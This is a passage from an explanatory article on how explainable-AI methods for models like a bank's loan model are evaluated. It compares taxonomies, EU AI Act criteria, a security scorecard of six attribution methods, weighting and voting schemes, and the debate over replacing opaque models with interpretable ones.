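| Changes the input | 7 | Deleting features |
| Changes the model | 6 | Retraining it or randomizing its weights |
| Sets up a special case | 2 | Using a dataset or model with a known answer |

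The levels are useful because they separate questions that papers often mix. A bank with a finished model can use measures from the first three levels to check its explanations. Retraining changes the model, so its results are better evidence about the explanation method in general than about a letter the bank has already sent.

Eighteen groups directly address fidelity and three more do so in part. Twelve address plausibility, two coverage, two consistency and one efficiency. A criterion with few measures isn't necessarily neglected. Efficiency may require only timing, whereas the 18 groups for fidelity partly reflect the lack of an accepted way to measure it.

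The imbalance between explanation types is harder to justify. Twenty-five groups of measures suit attributions, but researchers have used only six on concept explanations and two on text explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues think 17 groups could work for text, including the two already in use, but nobody has tested the other 15. Customers increasingly read explanations written by language models, so the type they are most likely to see has the fewest tested measures.

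A measure's popularity doesn't indicate its quality either. The measures in the largest group, with 119 papers, compare explanations with known or annotated answers. VXAI counts this group toward both fidelity and plausibility, because some of the answers come from planted features and others from people marking what they consider important. A high score on these measures could therefore reflect either fidelity or plausibility. Eight other groups rest on a single paper each.

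Security gets little attention. Two of the 41 groups, with ten and four papers, test whether explanations resist attacks on the input or the model. Both come under continuity, which also covers harmless changes, so a method could have a published continuity score without having been tested against an attack. None of the groups measures leakage. Nauta and colleagues also place privacy outside their scope, as a separate goal from explanation quality. That separation makes sense for a researcher studying explanations, but a bank deciding whether to send the letter has to consider both, because the letter that provides the explanation also leaks information.

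VXAI deliberately leaves out human trust and reliance, excluding papers whose only tests were with people. It still regards such tests as the gold standard for whether explanations help.

### Why sorting doesn't settle the matter

Better definitions would remove some of the confusion, but not its deeper causes. The most basic cause is that researchers usually have no known true explanation to check fidelity measures against. When two measures disagree, both therefore stay in use, and researchers propose new ones.

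Measures also depend on the form of the explanation. Nineteen of VXAI's 41 groups of measures suit only one type of explanation. The one-query check of a counterfactual, for instance, has no equivalent for attributions. Even size is counted in different units. The tree has one question, the zero-baseline attribution has three numbers, and the sentence "We refused your application because your debt is high relative to your income" has 13 words. VXAI puts all three counts in the same group, but they can't be compared directly, because 13 words don't make the sentence 13 times as complex as a tree with one question.

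New kinds of explanation make the problem worse. When Schiller and colleagues applied the Co-12 to attributions that explain a model's uncertainty, they used only four of the twelve properties: correctness, consistency, continuity and compactness. The other eight depended on the application or on users, or raised conceptual problems. The researchers also had to add a property, "conveyance", which is whether the attributions respond to a deliberate increase in the model's uncertainty. An attribution could do well on the four existing properties and still fail this one.

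Some qualities depend on the reader. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the sparsest explanations were not the clearest, although compactness is valued on the principle that "less is more" and people have limited attention. In their study, 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases with and without explanations from eight versions of Shapley values. With the sparsest version, the odds that a reviewer called the explanation clear were 32% below average. The clearest version, with odds 52% above average, ranked fifth of eight for sparsity.

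None of the automatic measures tested had a positive association with clarity or confidence. Three of the eight versions raised the odds of greater confidence by about half, but none reliably improved accuracy, so choosing the version that made analysts most confident would not have reliably made them more accurate. The study covers one family of attributions shown in one interface, so sparsity may matter more when explanations are much longer.

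Some methods also optimize the measures that researchers use to judge them. Wachter and colleagues' search looks for a counterfactual close to the applicant's file, so a good score for closeness mostly confirms that the search worked. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Nauta and colleagues, by contrast, see the greatest promise in building measures of explanation quality into the training of models. Both can be right if researchers judge the result with an independent measure, but many fidelity measures are not independent of each other because they delete or disturb features in similar ways.

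Finally, few measures have a threshold that separates good explanations from bad ones. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend comparing scores with naive or random baselines, such as the rule that approves every applicant. Such comparisons can show that an explanation is better than the baseline, but not that it is good enough to send to an applicant. Without thresholds, researchers sometimes use rough labels. Canha rated the speed of nine methods as "fast" or "slow", and eight were fast, so the ratings would be of little help in choosing between them.

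### One taxonomy or several?

The main argument for a single taxonomy is that it would make results easier to compare. Haag could combine 33 experiments on people because they all measured correct decisions. Nobody can do the same for stability if half the papers use the word for consistency across repeated runs and the other half for consistency across similar inputs. A shared taxonomy would also expose gaps, such as the missing measures for leakage, and show which tests might transfer to other types of explanation. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, 15 of their groups of measures suit all five explanation types or could be adapted to them, yet researchers rarely use a measure for more than one or two types. A fixed list would also make it harder for developers to report only the measures on which their method does well.

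The case for separate taxonomies begins with users' different needs. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) focuses on tables because researchers designed many explanation methods for images and text and rarely test them on tabular data. A measure that gives higher scores to smooth regions, for example, is meaningless for a loan file, which has no neighboring pixels.

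Priorities differ too. Dembinsky and colleagues put fidelity first, then consistency and continuity, then parsimony and plausibility. They describe coverage and efficiency as a bonus but accept that the order can change with the application. Coverage would have to rank higher for a malware analyst whose opponents may try to force empty explanations.

Whoever writes a single list of criteria also influences which method ranks highest. Canha compared nine methods on predictions of heart disease and favored Contextual Importance and Utility, which Canha's supervisor developed. The criteria rewarded methods that need no access to the training data and let users set the length of the explanation. These criteria are reasonable, and Canha discloses the connection, but someone who cared mainly about resistance to attack would have written a different list.

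The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about definitions and the second about priorities. Researchers could agree on one definition of "stability across repeated runs" while hospitals and banks weight it differently. But they cannot expect a single list to stay complete. The Co-12 grew to 17 properties when researchers added five based on legal practice, and Krutský and colleagues then reduced the 17 to six.

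### What European law leaves unmeasured

Krutský and colleagues chose their six qualities to help people apply the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 86 establishes a right to an explanation for systems the law classifies as high-risk. The right applies in seven of the eight high-risk areas, including employment, education and access to essential services, but not in critical infrastructure. Legal scholars dispute whether the Act requires explanation methods such as LIME or SHAP. If it doesn't, the bank may be able to meet its obligations another way.

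The six qualities are faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness, verifiability, actionability and scalability. Krutský and colleagues treat faithfulness as essential in every case and choose the others by the effect of the decision and the purpose of the explanation. A loan refusal affects access to a resource, so its explanation should also be verifiable and actionable. An applicant who wants to change the decision needs an intuitive and actionable explanation, while a bank employee checking the model against professional experience needs a robust and verifiable one. The same refusal may therefore need a different explanation method for each of them.

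This is more practical than asking every explanation to satisfy every criterion, but here too the papers use the same term differently. Krutský and colleagues use "verifiability" to mean that an expert can compare the explanation with existing knowledge, which is close to plausibility. *In Search of Verifiability* uses it to mean that people can check the AI's advice. If the bank's model relied on postcode, an accurate explanation could contradict the expert's knowledge and also give the applicant no way to check the decision.

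Their definition of robustness covers small changes to the input but doesn't mention attackers. This is a serious gap for a legal framework, because the people who produce an explanation may benefit from a false one. Krutský and colleagues cite an argument that liability law encourages companies to use explanation methods because explanations can help them identify the specific cause of harm. The same incentive could lead a company to prefer an explanation that attributes the harm to something else.

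*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) draws a different list of criteria from the same law: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. It divides robustness into stability and resistance to attack, which Krutský and colleagues leave out, but has no separate score for actionability. A method could therefore look suitable under one reading of the Act but not the other.

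Neither list covers leakage or whether people rely on the system appropriately. Leakage matters most for the first list's criterion of actionable advice, because three ways to secure the loan are enough to reconstruct the bank's decision rule. A letter could meet all six of Krutský and colleagues' criteria and still reveal the bank's model.

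## Scoring the methods on one set of criteria

To choose an explanation method, the bank needs scores for several methods, tested on the same models and against the same criteria. The study that Warnecke and colleagues first posted in 2019 comes closest to a common set of criteria that includes security. It predates many of the known attacks, but later security papers have kept its six criteria.

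### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues compared three white-box methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP) with three black-box ones (LIME, SHAP and LEMNA). LEMNA is a relative of LIME designed for security, which fits a weighted mix of linear models instead of a single one. The researchers rebuilt four published systems for the methods to explain, all of them neural networks:

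| System | What it reads | What it looks for | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Permissions, network addresses and other features of Android apps | Malware | 98.0% |
| Mimicus+ | 135 features of PDF files | Malicious documents | 99.4% |
| DAMD | Raw bytecode of Android apps | Malware | 94.9% |
| VulDeePecker | Snippets of C and C++ source code | Security holes | 90.8% |

They measured fidelity, which they call "descriptive accuracy", by the area under a deletion curve, so lower is better.

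For sparsity, they scaled the attributions to lie between −1 and 1 and calculated the share that falls within a distance $r$ of zero:

$$\text{MAZ}(r) = \int_{-r}^{r} h(v)\,dv$$

Here $h$ is the histogram of the scaled attributions, and MAZ stands for "mass around zero". The sparsity score is the area under this curve as $r$ goes from 0 to 1, which equals one minus the average absolute attribution. If the largest attribution is scaled to 1, the loan model's gradient scores 0.23, the zero-baseline attribution 0.44, and the attribution for the yes/no decision, (0, 0, −1), 0.67. This last explanation is the sparsest, but it leaves out income and savings, which the model uses. Warnecke and colleagues therefore require a method to have both fidelity and sparsity. Sparsity matters to an analyst with limited time. For one malicious app, LRP gave 14 features a scaled attribution above 0.2, and LEMNA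 gave 2,048.

The other four criteria concern security: coverage (their "completeness"), stability, efficiency and robustness to attack. Stability is the overlap of the top ten features across three runs (the top 50 for bytecode), and efficiency means that explanations arrive without delaying an expert's normal work. The numbers below are averages over the four systems:

| Method | Fidelity (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Coverage | Stability | Seconds per explanation | Robustness |
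|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | Incomplete | 0.353 | 0.21 | Weak |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | Incomplete | 0.289 | 180 | Weak |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | Incomplete | 0.279 | 4.8 | Weak |
| Plain gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | Complete | 1.000 | 0.005 | Weak |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | Complete | 1.000 | 0.30 | Weak |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | Complete | 1.000 | 0.05 | Weak |

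Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP, with LIME as the fallback when the model's internals are inaccessible. The table supports this recommendation but contradicts two of their supporting claims. They write that white-box methods rank better on every criterion, but LIME beat plain gradients on fidelity and was faster than Integrated Gradients. They also put the run-time of both recommended methods below 50 milliseconds, but Integrated Gradients averaged 300. Their figure for LRP is mistakenly the sum of the four systems' run-times rather than the average, which is 13 milliseconds.

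Scores varied widely between systems, which the averages don't show. On bytecode, Integrated Gradients scored 0.499 for fidelity and LIME scored 0.919, but on source code they scored almost the same, at 0.574 and 0.571. The test may also favor Integrated Gradients, the winner. Warnecke and colleagues deleted features by setting them to zero or to a neutral instruction, and Picard and colleagues proved that on linear models, setting deleted features to zero gives Integrated Gradients the best possible deletion score.

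### Why the black-box methods failed on coverage and stability

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA estimate each feature's influence by altering the input and measuring how the output changes, so they detect no influence if the output never changes. Suppose an approved applicant has an income of 0.5, savings of 0.4 and no debt. Setting any combination of these features to zero never brings the score below 0, so the bank approves all eight versions. A surrogate fitted to those decisions gives every feature a weight of zero.

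Malware detection is lopsided in the same way. A few features make an app look malicious, while a great many are compatible with a harmless one. Removing features often makes a malicious app look harmless but rarely changes how a harmless app is classified. Warnecke and colleagues found that a black-box method could sometimes work if 5% of the altered copies changed class. Only 31% of the harmless apps in Drebin+ reached that level, which left more than 65% of the whole dataset with useless explanations.

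This failure comes partly from explaining class labels rather than scores. If the bank returned scores, the same surrogate would give the approved applicant's income 0.40 and savings 0.20. The white-box methods' perfect mark is also less reliable than it looks. Warnecke and colleagues awarded it by definition, because these methods calculate directly from the network's weights, but a plain gradient can also be zero for every feature where the model's output is flat.

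The black-box methods' low stability comes from their random sampling. LIME's top ten features overlapped by 0.45 to 0.48 on three of the systems, but on bytecode its top 50 overlapped by only 0.04 and SHAP's by 0.007. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered copies per explanation, while a single app could have more than 500,000 features. More copies would have improved stability but increased run-time, so these methods' scores in both columns partly depend on the number of copies used.

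### What the scorecard left out

Warnecke and colleagues did not test robustness themselves. They graded all six methods "weak" because published attacks had fooled LIME, SHAP and white-box methods. Nobody had attacked LEMNA, but it relies on altered inputs as LIME does, so they assumed it would fail in the same way. The grade therefore means that a known attack should work in principle.

No analysts took part either. The researchers inspected the explanations themselves and found some real problems, such as a PDF detector that relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. The user studies give little reason to assume that analysts would have made better decisions with these explanations.

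The scorecard has no column for leakage, which would have counted against plain gradients, the fastest method but also one of the most useful to someone copying a model. Warnecke and colleagues even suggest such copying, known as model extraction, as a workaround for auditors without access to a network. The auditor trains a substitute on the network's outputs and explains the substitute with LRP. The substitute's top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 0.7 on Android apps and 0.55 on PDF files.

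The table also omits counterfactuals, and most of its columns would not suit them. Counterfactuals don't rank features, so there are no top-ranked features to delete, and two different counterfactuals for the same applicant can both be right.

### Repeats and extensions

Researchers first filled the gap in expert opinion. In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) tested nine methods on system logs, PDF malware and doctored images, and interviewed security experts. The researchers too preferred methods that work backward through the network over LIME and SHAP. The experts were unimpressed. One, with over ten years' experience, said that a log event ranked highly by about half the methods should not have been chosen at all. Another would accept only methods whose top feature was the average position of images in the PDF, a criterion that tests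 plausibility. The one method similar to a counterfactual, DeepAID, replaces a suspicious log event with a normal one, but the study showed it on only a single example.

Other researchers applied the six criteria to network traffic. *E-XAI* (Arreche, 2024) used them to evaluate SHAP and LIME and concluded that explanation methods still need improvement on these criteria before practical use. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (Arreche and Abdallah, 2025) tested Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLift, a relative of LRP that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. All three gave the same explanation each time they were rerun on a single case. DeepLift was much slower, taking 22 minutes to explain 10,000 cases from one dataset, while the other two took less than a second.

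Arreche and Abdallah also tested the white-box methods' coverage. They changed the two top-ranked features of each case and counted the explanation as valid if the predicted class changed. LRP passed for 96% to 100% of cases in each class of one dataset, but for none of the port scans in another. On a third dataset, no method passed for more than 46% of any class. The test measures something closer to fidelity, so these failures don't show that the methods lack coverage. Even a perfect explanation would fail if the model relied equally on ten features. Arreche and Abdallah attribute the failures to the two-feature limit, which they adopted because their software ran out of memory, yet they treat the successes as support for white-box coverage. Their comparison with SHAP and LIME is also uneven, because the earlier tests changed five features.

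A different approach scores each method by how well it serves a task. *Bridging the Explanation Gap in AI Security* (Lukas and Garcia, 2024) applied LIME, SHAP, Anchors and RISE to four kinds of model that detect attacks in encrypted traffic. The tasks were finding the features that would change a decision, improving a model by dropping unimportant features, and copying a model. Across 20 combinations of test and model, the detailed results put LIME first in seven, SHAP and RISE in five each, and Anchors in three. In one combination, altering a decision took 35 changes with SHAP and 36 with Anchors, compared with 27 with a random ranking.

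The copying task also brings leakage into the comparison. Lukas and Garcia give a higher score to an explanation that would help a thief build a closer copy of the model, but the bank would want to count that score against the method.

Even an explanation method's run-time depends on the model it explains. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, used TreeSHAP to explain 5,000 cases of network traffic. TreeSHAP took 701 seconds for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, but the random forest's explanations were more stable overall. Tolay also tried explaining only selected cases. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases, this reduced computation by 28% to 32% while explaining about 90% of the attacks the model had missed. The reduction was much smaller when most of the traffic was attacks.

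### Weights decide the winner

Suppose the bank accepts the 2019 table and cares only about fidelity and speed. To add the two together, it has to put them on the same scale. If the best of the six methods gets 1 and the worst gets 0, with run-time on a logarithmic scale, Integrated Gradients scores 1.00 for fidelity and 0.61 for speed, LRP 0.94 and 0.78, and plain gradients 0.57 and 1.00. The total is

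$$\text{score} = w \cdot \text{fidelity} + (1-w)\cdot\text{speed}$$

| Weight on fidelity, $w$ | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Plain gradients | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | Integrated Gradients |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.78 | LRP |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.91 | Plain gradients |

Each of the three methods ranks first under some reasonable weighting. Correcting LRP's run-time to 0.013 seconds puts LRP narrowly first at a weight of 0.2 as well, but plain gradients still rank first at 0.1.

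The run-time scale affects the ranking as much as the weights do. With run-time in plain seconds, LEMNA's 180 seconds gives all the other methods almost the same speed score, and Integrated Gradients scores highest whenever fidelity has a weight above 0.03. Even on the logarithmic scale, including LEMNA can change which method scores highest, although nobody would choose LEMNA on these figures. At a weight of 0.45, LRP scores highest among all six methods. Without LEMNA, SHAP becomes the slowest, the speed scores spread out and plain gradients score highest.

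A weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on any other. This is reasonable when better fidelity makes up for slightly lower speed, but much less so when high speed makes up for explanations that an attacker can falsify.

### Thresholds, shortlists and votes

Minimum thresholds prevent such trades. The bank could require a stability of at least 0.9 and a run-time of at most 0.1 seconds, then pick the method with the best fidelity. That would be LRP, or Integrated Gradients if the bank allowed half a second. The time limit therefore acts as a weight, and a harsh one, since a method that misses it by a millisecond is excluded. Thresholds are easiest to defend when the limit comes from outside, such as the time an analyst has for each alert. They can also exclude every method, as they would if the bank required better than "weak" robustness. That is useful to know,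 and a weighted sum would not show it because it would still rank one method first.

The bank can also avoid weights by discarding only the methods that another method matches or beats on every criterion. LRP beats LIME, LEMNA and SHAP on every measured column, so the bank would still have to choose among Integrated Gradients, LRP and plain gradients. Adding criteria usually makes the list longer. For example, LIME would be back on the list if the bank also valued methods that work without access to the model's parameters. The list also depends on averaging, because on source code alone LIME beat LRP on fidelity and would stay.

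The most elaborate proposal is *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025). Its software first filters 113 methods by the kind of data, model and explanation the user needs. The user then supplies scores for the remaining methods, and ten decision rules rank them. One rule adds weighted scores, while others measure the distance from an ideal method, the worst possible one or the average. A Borda count combines the ten rankings, giving $n-1$ points for first place among $n$ methods, $n-2$ for second, and so on down to zero for last.

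The ten rules all process the same scores and weights, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The Borda count can also change its winner when a losing method is removed. Suppose six rules rank LRP first, Integrated Gradients second and plain gradients third, and the other four rank Integrated Gradients first, plain gradients second and LRP third. Integrated Gradients wins with 14 points to LRP's 12, although six of the ten rules prefer LRP. Without plain gradients, which no rule ranks first, LRP wins by six points to four.

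Users can set the weights by rating each criterion from 1 to 10, by comparing criteria in pairs, or by using a formula called CRITIC. CRITIC gives more weight to criteria on which the methods differ widely and which don't overlap with other criteria. This removes personal judgment, but it can also leave out important criteria. All six methods in the 2019 table have the same grade for robustness, so CRITIC would give robustness no weight, even though it is the most serious weakness they share.

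The framework's developers report that LIME came first in 98.5% of their checks in one example and TreeSHAP in 94.3% in another. The checks vary the weights, but the printed formula adds the same amount to every weight and then rescales them to sum to one. If the bank starts with 0.5 for fidelity and 0.5 for speed, the weights never change, so the same method wins every check and its lead appears completely robust. A more demanding check would raise one weight while lowering another.

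The scores in the first example came from 70 people aged 18 to 22, who rated explanations of an image model on understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness, informativeness and satisfaction. None of these criteria measures fidelity, but the framework makes its users write down their criteria and weights, so others can object to them.

### A combined table

The results for each family of explanations can be listed side by side, but adding them up would be meaningless because the experiments used different data, models and measures. "Not tested" means that none of the studies measured that criterion.

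| Criterion | White-box attributions | LIME and SHAP | Global surrogates | Counterfactuals | Language models' stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Varies by method and test; Guided Backpropagation failed | Usually below Integrated Gradients and LRP in security tests | Agreement is easy to check, but the causes may differ | One query checks the claim, which is narrow | Often omits planted cues |
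| Stability across repeated runs | Perfect, unless the method adds noise | Poor with few samples | Not tested | Several different answers can be valid | Not tested |
| Coverage | Mostly assumed | Failed on most of one malware dataset | Not tested | Not tested | Always produces a reason, so uninformative |
| Sparsity | 0.87 to 0.89 in the 2019 study | 0.76 to 0.77 in the same study | Set by the tree's size, at a cost in agreement | Set by the distance measure | Not tested |
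| Speed | Usually under a second | 0.2 to 5 seconds in the 2019 study | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Effect on decisions | Small average gain, pooled with LIME and SHAP | Small average gain, pooled with white-box methods | Not tested | No clear gain on average | No clear effect in one experiment |
| Robustness to attack | Falsified on images; guarantees cover tiny changes | Falsified by models that recognize artificial inputs | Can hide a sensitive feature behind a correlated one | Few attacks studied; a query exposes false claims | Not tested |
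| Leakage | Gradients make copying much cheaper | Can reveal a person's private data | Can expose who was in the training data | Can make copying easier | Not tested |

Researchers have had many more chances to find faults in attributions, so the first two columns are the fullest and attributions look worse in one respect. The lack of recorded faults for a surrogate or a written explanation is not a reason to prefer it.

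The table also leaves out explanations that show similar cases. A bank could choose these if it ranked methods by their effect on decisions, but would rank them last on leakage.

### Should the bank explain the model or replace it?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and instead build interpretable ones, which people can follow directly. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) adds that explanations tend to be least accurate near the decision boundary, where people most need them. The one-question tree, for example, wrongly approves the refused applicant, whose debt is just below its cutoff.

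The argument is strong against surrogates but weaker against explanations that make a narrow claim. The statement "Cutting your debt to 0.41 would bring your score to the boundary" is exactly true, even though it leaves out almost everything about the model. Incomplete explanations like this one mislead readers when they are taken as complete.

A second reply is that interpretable models may perform worse. Bhusal and colleagues argue this for raw data such as system logs, where deep networks often do better than simple models. The argument is weaker for tables with a few dozen columns because, as Tolay notes, a compact decision tree may remain competitive with larger models on such data. A bank that wants an opaque model for loan files should therefore first show how many decisions the model would improve.

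Replacing the model with an interpretable one would also leave some problems unsolved. The loan formula is as interpretable as a model can be, yet the refused applicant still received several correct explanations that conflicted about income. This kind of model is also the easiest to steal. However, an auditor can check every explanation against the formula's three coefficients, which largely removes the problems of fidelity and coverage.

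Afroogh and colleagues go further than Rudin. In a position paper with nearly 50 authors, they argue that explanations added to opaque models cannot win users' trust honestly, because an explanation detailed enough to be faithful is too complicated for users, and simplifying it makes it unfaithful. They cite an experiment in which people trusted placebo explanations with no useful information about as much as genuine ones. They want domain experts to test and certify AI systems instead, as regulators approve medicines. Doctors, for example, used acetaminophen safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. They still support research by specialists on the insides of models, and accept that explanation tools help developers find faults.

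Some of the paper's evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. In a study of 457 clinicians, a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations failed to protect the clinicians, but a biased AI without explanations might have lowered accuracy just as much. The paper also treats users' trust as the main purpose of XAI. LIME's warning about the newsgroup classifier would fail by that standard, even though it was useful.

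Afroogh and colleagues also hold that a system that was always right would need no explanations. A refused applicant might disagree, since even after a correct refusal they would not know what to change before applying again. Certification instead establishes whether the system works well enough across many cases, which the bank needs to know whatever it puts in its letters. The comparison with medicines is weakest for refused applicants. A drug trial can follow everyone who takes part, but the bank never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid, so its tests cannot count mistaken refusals.
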